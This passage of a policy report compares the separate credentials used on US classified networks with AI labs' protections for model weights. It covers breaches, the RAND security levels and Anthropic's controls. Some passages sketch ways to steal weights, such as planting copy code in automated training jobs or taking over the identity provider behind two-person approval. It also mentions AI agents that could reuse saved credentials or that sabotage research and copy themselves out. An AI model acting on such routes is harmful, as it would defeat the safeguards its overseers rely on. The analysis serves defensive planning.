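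The Pentagon will have to do the same for the CAC and the unclassified certificate authorities. Sharing staff between the two systems should save some effort, because the NSA and DISA can choose methods and test products once for both, but they will still have to make the changes separately on each network.

The token programme's last attempt to strengthen its cryptography was a move to longer keys and newer methods, which Gould and colleagues describe as part of the original plans. By 2013 the NSA had dropped testing of stronger algorithms from that stage of the programme because the military's networks weren't ready for them.

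The cost will depend heavily on the timetable. New cards for 500,000 SIPRNet users would cost about $5 million at the earlier price. An extra appointment for each user would cost about $37 million in total, on the same assumptions as before. If the services changed each person's keys when the certificates came up for renewal, they would avoid most of the appointment cost, but the change would take at least three years. A faster timetable would require more special appointments and probably cause another surge of renewals three years later.

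## How well have separate credentials protected these networks?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider entering SIPRNet or JWICS with a login stolen from an unclassified network. This is weak evidence that separate credentials work, because the networks' isolation from the internet would have stopped most thieves anyway. The worst known losses came from people who already had permission to use the networks, and separate credentials do little to stop them.

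### Outsiders with stolen unclassified logins

In the summer of 2015, hackers broke into the unclassified email system of the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They used spear phishing (deceptive emails sent to chosen people), and officials suspected Russia, according to the German broadcaster DW. The military shut the system down for nearly two weeks, Fortune (2015) reported. Martin Dempsey, then the chairman, later said the intruders had stolen passwords and electronic signatures belonging to him and hundreds of other senior officers, according to SC Media's *Russian hackers breached Joint Chiefs' email system in 2015*.

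By 2015 most SIPRNet users had tokens, so a general's stolen password for unclassified email shouldn't have opened his SIPRNet account. Officials said that the hackers took no classified information, but the tokens probably weren't the reason. The hackers were on the unclassified network. To try the password on SIPRNet, they would have needed a SIPRNet terminal or a badly configured link between the networks, and no public account suggests that they had either.

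The SolarWinds attack of 2020 better illustrates why shared logins are dangerous. Hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a company whose software many organisations use to manage their networks, and used it to enter several government departments. The FBI, the NSA and other agencies said that Russia was probably responsible. CRN's *SolarWinds Hackers Got Into U.S. Justice Department's Emails* reports that Senator Ron Wyden told the *New York Times* that the hackers tricked the Treasury's login system into treating them as legitimate users, so they didn't have to guess usernames or passwords. An AI lab that relies on a single identity provider runs the same risk.

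After the SolarWinds hack, officials again said that classified systems were safe. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin told CNBC that the hackers had reached unclassified systems but that the department saw no break-in to classified ones, as CRN's *Unclassified Treasury Systems Hit By SolarWinds Hack* reported. The Justice Department, which lost control of some email accounts, had "no indication" of any effect on classified systems, according to Vanian (2021), in *Justice Department email accounts compromised in SolarWinds cyberattack*. The Energy Department said that the malware had reached only its business networks and had not affected the agency that manages the nuclear stockpile, DW reported.

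If the Treasury's classified systems had accepted users authenticated by its unclassified login service, the hackers could have forged logins to those systems too. They would still have needed a network connection to them, and officials didn't say whether the hackers ever reached a classified login page and failed there. The Energy Department's statement was about where the malware had spread, which depends on how the department divides its networks and may have nothing to do with its credentials. These were also early statements, and an investigation can find more later. Mnuchin qualified his with "at this point".

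SIPRNet's history supports the same conclusion. The network relied on passwords for about 15 years, and its two best-known security failures from that time were a malware infection in 2008 and the WikiLeaks disclosures of 2010. Neither involved a stolen NIPRNet login. There were no public cases of that attack for tokens to reduce, possibly because isolation was already stopping it. The tokens did remove a weakness, since people could no longer use the same password on both networks, but it is unclear how often an attacker could have exploited it.

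### The 2008 infection

Isolation has failed at least once. In 2010 William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, disclosed in *Foreign Affairs* that a foreign intelligence agency had put malware on a flash drive. Someone plugged the drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malware spread undetected through both classified and unclassified systems, and Lynn wrote that the attackers could use it to send data to servers under foreign control. He didn't say how much data they got, if any.

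A person carried the malware across the gap, so it didn't need a stolen login, and a SIPRNet token wouldn't have stopped the first infection. A machine certificate wouldn't have stopped it either, because an infected military laptop would still have been authorised. Tokens might have slowed the malware after that, since getting files from a protected server requires a login, but it could still have used any token that a user had unlocked.

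The Pentagon responded by temporarily banning removable drives, a more direct remedy than changing the logins. Removable media come up in many later reviews because a drive or disc is one of the few ways to bring malware into an isolated network or take data out.

### Manning and Teixeira used their own access

Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq with a clearance and authorized access to SIPRNet. In 2010 she downloaded hundreds of thousands of documents, copied them to discs and a memory card, and gave them to WikiLeaks. SecureIDNews' *Air Force evaluating new SIPRNet smart card* (2012) described the SIPRNet tokens as a response to leaks of this kind. But the Army would have issued Manning a token, and she could have used it to download the same files.

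A token might have made one part of Manning's plan harder. American prosecutors later alleged that in March 2010 she asked Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, to help crack a password stored on a SIPRNet computer. The password would have let her log on under someone else's username, making her harder to trace. Prosecutors didn't allege that the attempt worked, and by then she had already sent WikiLeaks most of the material. If administrators had switched off password login for that account, the cracked password would have been useless. Tokens therefore only partly address the Manning case, because they make it harder for an insider to pose as someone else but don't limit what she can take while logged on as herself.

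Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a Top Secret clearance and access to JWICS. He posted intelligence documents in Discord chat groups in 2022 and 2023. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year prison sentence. He needed broad access to maintain the systems, but he didn't need to read the intelligence on them. The Air Force's inspector general found that people in his unit had seen him looking at material unrelated to his job and hadn't properly reported it.

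The public accounts don't describe how he logged in to JWICS, but the method makes little difference here because the government had cleared him and given him an account, so he would have been entitled to any credential it required. A separate token couldn't have prevented the leak. Tighter limits on which documents a technician could open, or a supervisor who acted on the warnings, might have prevented it.

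### Snowden and the borrowed certificate

Edward Snowden's case comes closer to a credential failure. He was a contract system administrator for the NSA in Hawaii. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016) reports that he removed more than 1.5 million documents. According to the committee, he used his administrator access to search colleagues' personal drives and obtained colleagues' credentials "through misleading means".

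*Congressional Notification* (Bauman, 2014), a one-page memo to Congress from the NSA's head of legislative affairs, gives the most specific account of the credentials. According to the memo, a civilian employee admitted to the FBI that he had let Snowden use his PKI certificate on NSANet, the agency's internal classified network. The certificate gave Snowden access to information that the employee knew the NSA had denied him. The employee also typed his certificate password at Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, and Snowden captured it without his knowledge. The NSA revoked the employee's clearance, and he resigned in January 2014.

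Time's *NSA Memo Says Snowden Tricked Colleague to Get Password* noted that Snowden had publicly denied stealing a password. The memo rests on the employee's admission, and he had some reason to present himself as the victim of a trick, though admitting that he had shared the certificate at all ended his career. The House committee adds only limited independent support, because it relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with Snowden's co-workers and chose not to interview Snowden or possible trial witnesses. The committee also refers to "colleagues", while the memo describes Snowden borrowing only one person's certificate. The memo says that the NSA also removed a service member and a contractor from access, but it doesn't explain what they had done.

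If the memo is right, the NSA's access controls had blocked Snowden from certain information, so he needed someone else's certificate to reach it. This is rare public evidence of a credential stopping a determined insider, though only until a colleague helped him.

A hardware token like SIPRNet's would probably have limited Snowden to a single session with the employee's credentials. The memo doesn't say where the employee kept his private key, but the captured password gave Snowden "even greater access", which suggests that the key was in a file on a computer or server, where Snowden could use it again later. If the key had been on a chip, the employee could still have put his card into Snowden's reader and typed the PIN. But once he took the card away, Snowden would have lost access, even with the captured PIN, unless he had found a way to keep the session open.

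A credential from a different authority wouldn't have helped, because both men were authorized to use NSANet. A token also wouldn't have limited what Snowden could do with his own administrator account. It isn't clear how many documents he got through the borrowed certificate rather than his normal privileges, so the share that better credentials would have protected is unknown.

### What the NSA fixed afterwards

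In June 2013, the month of the first disclosures, the NSA began a security programme called Secure-the-Net, which eventually included 40 measures. The NSA's director wanted all of them finished by June 2015, and that month the agency told Congress it had completed 34. The Department of Defense Inspector General then examined seven measures that dealt with administrators and other people with special access, and reported in August 2016.

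| Measure | Inspector general's finding |
|---|---|
| Create a new system of administrator levels | Done |
| Count administrators and remove access they don't need | Done |
| Require two people for entry to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require a two-stage login for administrators | Partly done |
| Monitor what privileged users do | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done effectively |
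| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not done effectively |

The two-stage login matters most here. Three years after Snowden's leaks, the NSA still hadn't extended it to all its high-risk administrators, and officials told auditors that they had no formal process for deciding who should get it first. The agency agreed with the auditors' recommendation, but its plan left out some system and network administrators. The auditors also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, and a strong login protects a server less when someone can physically reach it.

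The NSA, which runs SIPRNet's root authority, struggled to impose strong logins on its own administrators even just after a deeply embarrassing leak, so other organisations should expect the same work to take years. However, the audit is now ten years old, and the NSA may have finished the work since. Most of the numbers are also blacked out in the public version, which was released through a Freedom of Information Act request (Government Executive, 2017).

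### A separate network with shared passwords

The CIA had a worse failure on DevLAN, the network where its Center for Cyber Intelligence wrote hacking tools. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing material about those tools under the name Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in the spring of 2016. The range is wide because the agency had no good record of what people did on the network.

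DevLAN was separate from the CIA's main network, but its users shared administrator passwords. An agency can't tell who used a shared password, or withdraw it from one person without changing it for everyone. The network also had no effective controls on removable media, and users could access old data indefinitely. Most of the sensitive tools weren't compartmented, so a user who needed one could often reach others.

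Separation may even have weakened security. The CIA already had monitoring and other safeguards on its main network, but they didn't cover special-purpose systems such as DevLAN. The teams that ran those systems had built them outside the central computer department's control because they wanted speed and freedom. DevLAN nonetheless had its official security certification and met every requirement then in force. An organisation that moves its most valuable data to a separate system has to monitor that system too, or the data may end up less protected than ordinary email on the main network.

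The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have DevLAN's Gold folder, which held the final versions of the tools. It reasoned that the folder was better protected than the rest of the network and, at several terabytes, harder to copy out. It also noticed that WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when newer ones in the folder would have been easier to use. This is some evidence for putting a second barrier around the most valuable files inside an already separate network, though it doesn't show how much the barrier helped and how much the folder's size did.

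In 2022, a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft. Prosecutors said that managers had taken away his administrator rights after he abused them, but that he had secretly left an administrator session open on a server and used it to get the rights back. Cancelling a credential prevents new logins but doesn't necessarily end a session that is already running, so whoever revokes a credential also needs a way to close the holder's sessions.

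### Logins on JWICS

Wyden obtained the CIA report from the Justice Department, which had used it as evidence in court. In June 2020 he sent it to John Ratcliffe, the director of national intelligence, with a letter about security across the intelligence agencies. Congress had exempted those agencies from the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity orders because it expected them to do better than the rest of the government. Wyden wrote that the exemption "was a mistake", according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

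In his letter, Wyden wrote, among other concerns, that JWICS wasn't using multi-factor authentication, according to Smith's *Sen. Wyden Questions IC's Cybersecurity Posture*. Wyden sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee and was in a good position to know. If he was right, the Top Secret network had a weaker login in 2020 than the Secret one, nearly a decade after SIPRNet's tokens began to appear. Individual agencies might still have required a second factor on their own systems or at their own doors. Wyden also complained that intelligence agencies hadn't put multi-factor logins on the systems that manage their internet domain names, and that 22 recommendations from the intelligence community's inspector general were still outstanding, according to Nextgov's *CIA Report Prompts Call for DHS Cyber Authority Over Intelligence Agencies* (2020).

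JWICS apparently had no second login factor for years, yet its known losses still came from insiders. This makes it harder to credit SIPRNet's tokens with keeping outsiders out, and it fits the view that physical isolation provides most of the protection against them. The evidence is weak, though, because the government would be even less likely to disclose a break-in on JWICS than one on SIPRNet.

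The rules have since become stricter. In January 2022 President Biden signed a memorandum that gave agencies 180 days to introduce multi-factor authentication and encryption, Federal News Network reported. The memorandum, *Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense, and Intelligence Community* (White House, 2022), applied to all intelligence agency and military systems, so it covered JWICS. Whether JWICS met the deadline isn't public.

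President Trump rescinded that memorandum in 2026. The replacement, the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems*, requires classified systems to meet or exceed the government's ordinary cybersecurity standards unless the Committee on National Security Systems decides otherwise. It also gave the committee 90 days to decide which directives issued under the old memorandum to keep. So the requirement for a second factor hasn't simply disappeared, but the committee now determines its exact form. The position is clearer for SIPRNet, because the Department of Defense barred password-only logins in October 2025, with narrow exceptions. That order doesn't cover Top Secret networks.

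### How the certificate systems did in tests

Breaches reveal only the failures serious enough to become public. The Pentagon's testers also looked for faults before anyone exploited them, and several they found affect whether a cancelled login stops working.

During a 2016 test, a registration authority using a new reporting tool happened to find about 500 certificates that were still active after officials had terminated the tokens that held them. DOT&E noted that the system should have revoked them automatically. Certificates from wiped tokens were harmless, but anyone who found a lost token and knew its PIN could perhaps still have logged in. DOT&E didn't say how many of the certificates were on lost tokens, or whether other registration authorities had the same problem. Those authorities might not have known, since this one found the problem by chance.

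The same test showed that the system gave trusted agents too much power. An agent resetting a PIN could accidentally renew a certificate, though the rules reserve that decision for registration officials.

DOT&E reported that in the next large test, which ended in March 2021, systems couldn't always reach the list of revoked certificates within the required time, so a user with a revoked certificate might get into a restricted system. This fault would have added to the hours that a revocation already takes to spread.

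DOT&E also judges whether each system is "survivable", meaning that it can withstand a cyberattack and keep doing its job. The results differed sharply.

| System | What it does | Rating | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token management system | Issues and cancels SIPRNet tokens | Survivable | No operational testing in fiscal year 2025 |
| Machine certificate system | Issues certificates to devices on NIPRNet and SIPRNet | Not survivable against moderate threats | Officials fixed all but one problem but did no further operational cyber testing before full deployment |
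| Alternate token system | Issues extra tokens on NIPRNet, including for administrators | Not survivable against moderate threats | Officials fixed many problems; testers tried it again by July 2024, and the findings are classified |

The system that matters most for keeping user logins separate got the good rating, but the machine certificate system is still a serious weakness. An attacker who got a certificate for his own computer might pass SIPRNet's device check, though he would still need a user's token. DOT&E hasn't described the flaws publicly, so this is only an example of what might go wrong.

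The delay in fixing these problems is also worrying. In its report for 2023, DOT&E wrote that the programme office had no plan to fix all the remaining problems in the machine certificate system the following year, and that officials needed to monitor token manufacturers more closely. A year later, all but one of the machine certificate problems had a fix, according to DOT&E, but nobody had attacked the repaired system in an operational test to check the fixes. The agencies are now moving parts of the PKI to cloud hosting, and DOT&E has called for new tests because the move could introduce new weaknesses.

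### Why nobody outside can calculate a success rate

Measuring how many attacks separate credentials have prevented would require knowing how often intruders tried unclassified credentials on classified systems and how often those credentials worked. The government doesn't publish either number, and even its own logs might not be clear enough to determine them. When a SIPRNet server rejects a NIPRNet certificate, it may have stopped a spy or a service member who used the wrong card by mistake. A count of rejected logins would also leave out intruders who couldn't reach the login because the network was isolated, and those who didn't try a stolen credential because they knew it wouldn't work.

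Successful attacks are hard to count too. The CIA's task force admitted that if a foreign state had stolen the Vault 7 tools and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known in October 2017, and that the same was true of most data on the agency's special-purpose systems. The public list of breaches therefore leans heavily toward leakers, who want people to see what they took. It is less likely to include spies, who try to hide their thefts and are the main people separate credentials are meant to stop. The 2026 White House memorandum orders new reporting rules so that officials can see incidents across the whole government, which suggests they couldn't do so reliably before.

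Test results have the same gap. In 2016 a team that simulates enemy attacks on military networks found what DOT&E called a "significant PKI vulnerability", and the details went into a classified memo. So did the main findings on the machine certificates. The public part of the record has also become harder to find. On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website, according to the watchdog group POGO, which has posted copies. The Pentagon cited operational security.

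An experiment could separate the effect of the credentials from that of the isolation. Testers would start from a computer already connected to SIPRNet, with working NIPRNet logins for several users and administrators, and see what they could open. They could then try again with control of a NIPRNet help desk or a copy of the personnel records. The military's own teams may well have run a similar test, but they haven't published the results.

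## What are AI labs doing and being asked to do about separate identities?

Two detailed public proposals for protecting model weights call for isolated networks, vetted staff and strict limits on access. Neither explicitly calls for an identity system separate from the company's own, though a lab would struggle to meet the strictest requirements without one. Anthropic requires a hardware key and a second person's approval before an employee can access its weights. It also lists single sign-on among its controls, and its main public account of them doesn't mention a separate identity provider.

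### RAND's five security levels

Much of the debate uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024) based largely on interviews with about 30 security and AI experts. Each level describes the attackers a lab could probably keep out. Security Level 1 (SL1) covers amateurs, SL2 covers professional hackers who make only a moderate effort, and SL3 covers organised criminals and disloyal employees. SL4 covers the ordinary operations of leading state hackers, and SL5 covers the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

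Most of the login requirements come at the lower security levels. SL1 includes single sign-on, which gives attackers fewer logins to target. At SL2, anyone handling the weights must use a hardware security key, and must use it again if more than a minute or so has passed since the last check. At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts how much data comes out, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. Nobody has permanent access, and employees with access go through extensive screening every six months.

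The top two levels add these requirements.

| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | No one person or pair can physically reach the weights without further approval. Changes to the code that handles them wait for review, for example for 24 hours | Nobody works on the system alone. Nobody can recover a lost key |
| Network | Weights stay on physically separate machines with a few controlled connections. Hardware limits how much data can leave, for example to 5 percent of the weights' size a year | Weights stay on a completely isolated network, from which at most 50 GB may leave each month, or in sealed devices that run the model but can't output its weights |
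| Staff | An insider-threat programme covers everyone with internal access. People with direct access face reliability checks like those in the military's nuclear weapons programme | Protection matches that for Top Secret compartmented information, without government accreditation. People who handle sensitive material get personal protection |

RAND doesn't mention a second identity provider at any security level. Its single sign-on requirement even favors using one provider for everything, and a lab could follow it literally by putting an SL4 weight store behind the corporate login.

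However, RAND also requires independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent only if it would still hold after all the others failed. If the same identity provider checks both a lab's hardware keys and its two-person approvals, the two count as one layer, because an intruder who controls that provider can defeat both. This rule is a better argument for a separate identity system than any of RAND's login requirements. Still, a lab could reach the required number with defences that don't depend on logins, such as guards and limits on outgoing data.

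The ban on key recovery at SL5 is stricter than SIPRNet's rules. A SIPRNet user who loses a token gets a new one, and the CA's operators keep a copy of the encryption key. At SL5, anything encrypted with a lost key can't be recovered. The ban stops an attacker from talking a help desk into resetting a credential, but a lab would have to plan carefully to avoid losing a model, and RAND cites an estimate of nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra.

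RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The measures most likely to harm productivity and collaboration were the most controversial. RAND concluded that no lab could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

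RAND's later study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applies a similar scale to research ideas. These are harder to confine than weights because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and people can reveal them in conversation. A second login for the weight store would not protect an idea written in an ordinary company document. RAND's main remedy is to divide the ideas into compartments and give people access only to those they need, much as the intelligence agencies do on JWICS.

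### A draft standard for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to work out how a lab could build to SL5, RAND's top security level. Its participants include decision-makers at AI labs, national security leaders, data centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group wants labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

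*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the group's first draft (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes a network with no outside connections. Weight enclaves inside it hold the most sensitive models. The whole network is in shielded rooms built to the government's specifications for handling compartmented intelligence, but the company's own security chief approves the rooms.

The company also replaces clearances with its own five sensitivity levels. Staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the government's and repeat the screening every 13 to 18 months, depending on their level. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must always be present. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the strongest substitute for clearances that a private company could feasibly run. They leave open whether it is good enough, since a company can't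 investigate people as a government can.

The draft covers logins only for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run models. Each chip would get a secret identity key during manufacture. When the chip starts up, it records which software it has loaded and signs the record with a protected key. Other machines check that signature before sending the chip sensitive data. SIPRNet's machine certificates identify a device in a similar way, but this check also covers the software running on it.

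This version of the standard has no rules for human logins, but it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. A lab could set up a second login system much sooner, so the omission doesn't mean the task force thinks login rules are unimportant. The complete standard will build on Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's security requirements for cloud systems that hold Secret information, so it may include stricter login rules.

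Isolation would also force a lab to separate some of its identity system, because a network with no outside connections can't check logins against the corporate identity provider and needs its own way to verify them. But the lab could undo much of the benefit by copying accounts from the corporate directory every night, or by enrolling anyone who shows a corporate badge.

The draft leaves open whether weight enclaves need different logins from the rest of the isolated network. If the same administrators manage both, an intruder who captures the research side might get into the enclaves too. The hardware limit on outgoing data is therefore valuable, because it slows the theft of a large model even when the thief has a valid login, whether that thief is an outsider or a trusted employee.

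### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. On its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) again listed two-party controls, along with multi-factor authentication and a check on each user's access.

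The company's statements range from controls already in place to plans it may never carry out.

| Control | Published position | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware key for access to weights | Required | Stated practice in May 2025 |
| Second person's approval | Required | Stated practice in May 2025 and July 2026 |
| Limits on data leaving the weight environment | Preliminary version in place | Stated practice, with improvements promised |
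| Logs of all critical AI development, with AI looking for threats from insiders | Planned | Public goal in July 2026 |
| Isolated network for weights | May become necessary | Under study in 2026 |
| Separate identity provider for weights | Not mentioned in the 2025 account | Unknown |

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which sets out the company's safety goals, doesn't mention a second identity provider. This is weak evidence about whether Anthropic has one, because the roadmap omits some details to avoid telling attackers too much about the company's current protections, and a second identity provider is the kind of detail a company might withhold. Anthropic does mention single sign-on, but this doesn't settle the matter because the company doesn't specify which systems the single login opens.

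If an attacker steals one engineer's login, two-person approval means he still needs someone else to approve his request. But if he controls the identity provider that authenticates both people, he can register a new security key on each account, make the request as the engineer, and grant it as the approver. Two-person approval protects against a compromised identity provider only if the approver proves her identity in a way the provider doesn't control.

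Anthropic's 2025 controls also don't aim to stop state hackers who target the company specifically, or insiders who already have or can request access to systems that process weights. These insiders are the counterparts of Manning, Teixeira and Snowden. Anthropic's two-person rule should make theft harder for such insiders, but the company didn't claim to be secure against them.

Some critics doubt that Anthropic meets even this narrower standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the company promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies run large cloud services, and a separate login for a lab's staff wouldn't restrict a cloud company's administrators. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including multi-factor authentication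 and approval for access.

In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to move its weights to isolated networks. A year later, Anthropic (2026) doubted that this would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. It still planned to finish the first phase of its study, and by April 2026 it had begun two experimental research projects on security.

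The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for the whole industry once AI can automate the work of large research teams, but the company doesn't promise to reach that level if its competitors don't. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy was firmer, committing Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. The company now argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

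Anthropic's controls aren't a reliable guide to those at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. OpenAI's security chief, a former security chief of Google DeepMind and Anthropic staff contributed to the SL5 draft, but that doesn't commit any of the companies to it. One of the task force's leaders gave a personal estimate in a May 2025 talk, *Security*, that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that the most advanced were perhaps doing some SL4 work. The labs may have improved since.

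### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish details of how they prevent public safety risks. Anthropic was the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours in urgent cases. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* gives leaks of model weights as an example of such an incident.

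These duties leave developers to choose their own login systems, but a developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. For example, a lab that promised in its framework to keep a separate identity system for its weights could be fined for quietly dropping that system. That risk may lead companies to describe their controls vaguely.

The reporting rule also helps only if a lab notices the theft, and a lab could miss a quiet one because copying weights leaves the originals in place. The CIA admitted a similar risk after Vault 7. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law that would likewise treat the theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

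Some people want the government to do much more. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that market forces alone won't bring labs to SL5, even though companies want to protect their intellectual property. A plausible reason is that a lab would bear only part of the harm if someone used its stolen model in an attack.

The main objection is that such security would slow research. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rules could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. A lab that accepted these limits while its competitors didn't could fall behind, the same problem that led Anthropic to weaken its promise to pause.

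### Labs have fewer users but more programs

A lab would have far fewer people to enrol than the military. RAND's SL3 limits allow at most 170 people in total, while SIPRNet has had about 500,000 users. At the rough SIPRNet estimate of $75 per enrolment, issuing credentials to all 170 would cost less than $13,000.

Researchers' work is harder to confine, though. They may change their code and rerun an experiment several times a day, and common tools for studying or debugging a model need full access to its weights. Under SL3, those tools could work as they do now only on an isolated network. As a compromise, RAND suggests a server that accepts any code a researcher uploads but lets only a small amount of data out.

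Programs also use the weights far more than people do. A training job reads and changes them constantly, usually with nobody there to enter a PIN, so it needs a machine credential. That credential may give access to more than any researcher's does.

An attacker could use automated training jobs to get around a second login. Suppose a lab gives its engineers a separate hardware key for the weight enclave, but its corporate code system sends new training jobs there automatically. An attacker who steals an ordinary corporate login could add a few lines to a training program that copy the weights elsewhere. The enclave would run the program with a valid machine credential, so the attacker would never need the hardware key.

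To prevent this, RAND requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code at SL3 and adds the waiting period at SL4. Thiergart and colleagues go further by banning interactive coding inside weight enclaves and allowing only tested, signed programs to run there. The signing key then matters as much as any login, because if the lab keeps it on the corporate network, an intruder there could sign their own program and send it into the enclave.

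### AI agents as users

AI agents make this harder because, unlike ordinary programs, they choose many of their own actions. Anthropic plans to have AI search its development logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, including both people and AI systems. Investigators can tell people from AI agents only if each agent has its own credential, which the Pentagon's rules allow.

An agent that uses a researcher's login might also be able to approve requests in her name. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. If labs gave AI a larger part in approvals, a two-person rule could gradually come to require only one person and a model, or even two copies of the same model. Two copies would probably make the same mistakes, and an attacker who could trick one could probably trick the other.

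Under the SL5 draft, a model can design and run research experiments, but the experiments run outside the weight enclave with limited privileges. An agent that writes harmful code, by mistake or on purpose, therefore can't run it next to the weights. The draft doesn't yet include measures aimed specifically at AI systems that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out, though Thiergart and colleagues expect to address this in later versions.

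Narrow permissions don't help much if an agent can find someone else's credential. An agent can easily use a password saved in a file. A hardware key that a person must touch is much harder to use, though an agent on that person's computer could still use a session the person had already opened.

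## Which parts of the government system depend on clearances and state power?

An AI lab can build the technical part of the SIPRNet system without anyone's permission. It can run its own CA, buy tokens, check staff in person before issuing the tokens, and require two people for dangerous operations. But it can't search the government files that investigators use to vet people, and the laws that protect classified information don't cover its secrets.

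The Committee on National Security Systems relies on two safeguards against abuse by the people who run the Secret-level PKI. Agencies choose trustworthy people and train them, and they divide the work so that abuse takes more than one person. Dividing the work requires no state power. For example, the committee bars auditors from holding any other trusted role and requires auditors who review logs by hand to examine at least a third of the new records each month, and a company could adopt both rules. Choosing trustworthy people is harder to copy because the government does it largely through clearances.

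### What a clearance adds

Before Diaz could get her SIPRNet token, the government had to clear her. She filled in a questionnaire about her past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators compared her answers with police, court and credit records and with FBI and other agency files. A private screening firm can find many of the court and credit records, but it can't ask an intelligence agency whether an applicant has been meeting foreign spies.

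An official then judges the results against 13 published guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money problems and past mishandling of protected information. If any doubt remains, the official must favour national security and refuse the clearance. Some agencies also require a polygraph.

The government keeps checking people after it clears them. It used to reinvestigate them about every five years, but it now relies on continuous vetting, in which automated searches look for new problems such as an arrest. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances, reports about 984,000 contractor enrolments in continuous vetting. A person still has to look into each alert. The number of alerts waiting for further investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* from the Performance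 Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting.

Finally, Diaz signed a non-disclosure agreement with the government, and she could go to prison for leaking. The Espionage Act allows up to ten years for each unauthorised disclosure of national defence information, and more for passing it to a foreign government. These measures didn't stop Manning, Snowden or Teixeira, who all had clearances. We don't know how many other people the measures deterred or kept out.

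### Who may run the Secret-level PKI

The committee applies these requirements to everyone in a trusted role, from the operators of the CA to a trusted agent at a remote radar site. Each must be a US citizen with a final Secret clearance and no felony conviction, and must work for a member agency or one of its contractors. They must also never have had a clearance denied or revoked. The government can grant a temporary clearance, normally for up to a year, while an investigation continues, but someone with only a temporary clearance can't issue tokens.

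CA operators and auditors need a deeper investigation covering the past ten years, or the period since they turned 18 if that is shorter. The equipment has to be in a facility that agency security officials have approved for information classified at least Secret.

A lab can copy some of these requirements, such as written appointments, training and a ban on reappointing anyone it removed for negligence. It can't look up whether the government once refused someone a clearance, and it generally can't require citizenship.

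### How a private company gets onto SIPRNet

An AI company that wins a Pentagon contract to install a model on SIPRNet needs a facility clearance, the government's decision that a company, as opposed to a person, may have classified information. The company can't apply for one itself. A government agency or a contractor that already has a facility clearance must sponsor it, under the industrial security rules in *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations).

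The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most of these cases. It checks that the company is organised under US law, is located in the United States and has a record of honest dealing. It also examines foreign ownership. A foreign investor doesn't automatically disqualify a company, but might if it has the power to influence the company's management. The company's senior manager and security officials need their own clearances.

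A company with a facility clearance still needs DCSA to approve its safeguards before it can store classified material. If an alarm protects the room, the eCFR rules on safeguarding require the people monitoring it to have Secret clearances, even if they work outside the company. The company's engineers also need their own clearances, and they must use tokens from the Pentagon's PKI because the Pentagon doesn't accept contractors' certificates on SIPRNet.

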